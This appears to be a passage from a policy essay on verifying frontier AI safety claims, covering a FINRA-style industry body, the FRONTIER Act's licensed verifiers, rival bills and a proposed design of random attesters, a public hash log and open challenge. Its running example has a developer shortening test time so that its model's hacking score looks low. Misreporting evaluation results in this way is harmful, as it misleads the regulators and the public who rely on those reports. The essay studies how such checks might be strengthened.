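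The idea spread quickly. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Fortune (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise such a body because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulating organisations. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year and said other lab leaders agreed at a high level. In mid-September, Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about it.

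Its independence would depend on details that are still undecided. Most of the money would come from the industry, and the companies would help develop the first tests. Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board and says the body should eventually write secret tests of its own. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has repeatedly called the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Olson explains the worry that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs would preserve their lead. Hassabis's exemption for smaller models partly addresses this worry, but a start-up would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

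### What legal power adds

The FRONTIER Act goes further than a voluntary body. It would create an official in the Commerce Department to license independent verification organisations. A developer would have to hire one of these organisations if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low, including risks from models it used only internally.

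Supporters of a single authority usually start with access, since no coalition of universities and non-profits can order Calder to open its records. Legal power could also deal with statements that are true but misleading. The bill would forbid developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their reports on a model, including about its risk assessments. If Calder gave Wren only ten minutes per problem to get a low score, reporting the 12% result could break this rule even though the figure was correct. A signature or a transparency log could not show that the result was misleading.

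Another reason to keep the number of attesters small is that each additional one could leak a company's weights or training methods. Under the bill, companies could impose narrow security rules on verifiers and remove trade secrets from public reports. The Commerce Department could see the full version and rule on whether the company had removed too much. That would settle publication disputes more clearly than private negotiation.

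An authority can also act fast in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend a model with an order that took effect when the company received it. Setting up the system would be much slower. The official would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed, and the first report could take another six months, so it might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

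The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This undercuts the usual case for an authority, which is that somebody should answer for a bad verdict. A small verifier might refuse the work without some protection, because one disaster could bankrupt it. But the bill gives so much protection that the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence, so a lot would depend on the official who grants it.

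Companies and many lawmakers want one set of rules. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards over "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte published. A single standard makes scores easier to compare, but it can also lead attesters to make the same mistakes, which a network is meant to avoid. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

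Even a strong version of this law would cover only one of Calder's three claims, the hacking score, because only that claim bears on catastrophic risk. The clinic would still need other attesters for the claims about leaked patient records and the clinic's one-page summary.

### Where the proposals stand

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. In September, ten members from both parties urged House leaders to advance AI legislation immediately, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). OpenAI backed the bill the same month.

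By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte, who co-led the original, had not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan were still talking. Two competing proposals had also appeared. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. All three proposals would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, and MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verifiers.

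Any of them would be hard to enact. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that AI legislation would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

An accord between the White House and six companies sets the nearest deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and carries no penalties, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced unreliable pollution reports in Gujarat.

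### Licensed attesters, a public log and open challenge

The two approaches can be combined, with an authority to open doors and enforce decisions and a network to do the checking. For Calder's hacking score, a mixed design could work like this:

1. A regulator licenses attesters and publishes the list, with its reasons for each admission and removal. Insurers and hospitals can keep stricter lists of their own.
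2. Calder puts the hash of Wren's weights and the test plan in a public log before the test. Witnesses outside the regulator sign the log.
3. The regulator picks three licensed attesters at random and pays them from a fund that all developers pay into. Each logs a hash of its result before seeing the others' results.
4. The attesters publish their results. Confidential evidence stays with the regulator, but its hash goes into the log.
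5. Anyone, licensed or not, can challenge the result by submitting a record of a failure that others can replay. If other licensed attesters confirm the record, it overrides the earlier results, and the regulator decides whether to restrict the model.

The FRONTIER Act already contains some of this, including licences, access and a power to order new assessments that reproduce earlier findings. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. But the July version would let each company satisfy the rule by hiring one verifier of its choice, so Calder's claim could have just one attester however many verifiers were in the market. Calder would also publish the edited report on its own website, where it could later change the text. Logging a hash of the full report would cost almost nothing and would show whether the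 copy in Calder's files was still the original.

Using three attesters would be affordable, but the people who can do the work are scarce. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so three such studies would take the equivalent of seven or eight for each company.

Open challenge needs some protection from abuse, since competitors could use AI models to write hundreds of convincing but invented failures. A deposit that challengers get back if the record proves genuine would discourage this, though it would have to be small enough for a student to afford. Honest challengers need protection too, because testing Wren's hacking skills might break Calder's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith research, provided researchers follow established good practice.

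The mixed design gives up the fourth premise, since it has an official list. It still relies on the first, because the regulator is now the single issuer that might fail unnoticed, for example by licensing only attesters that are friendly to the industry. The log would make such a pattern easier to spot, and outsiders could get around the biased licensing by showing that a model had failed. However, they could do this only with models they can use, so if Calder kept a model for its own staff, nobody outside the licensed group could challenge a claim about it.

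The law would satisfy much of the second premise by forcing Calder to give auditors access, although they still can't rule out deception. The fifth premise would be easier to meet, because the regulator and a few large buyers can act on behalf of everyone else. But they have to be willing to act, and a government that depends on Calder's models might not be.

The third premise still applies in full, since a licence can't make attesters independent. Suppose six of nine licensed attesters come from the same small professional circle. A random panel of three would come entirely from that circle 24% of the time and have a majority from it 77% of the time. The regulator could instead draw one attester from each of three groups, such as non-profits, security firms and universities, but if it required all three to use the same test, they would share that test's faults. The July version of the FRONTIER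 Act would let each verifier propose its own methods for the regulator to approve, which would reduce this risk but make the results harder to compare.
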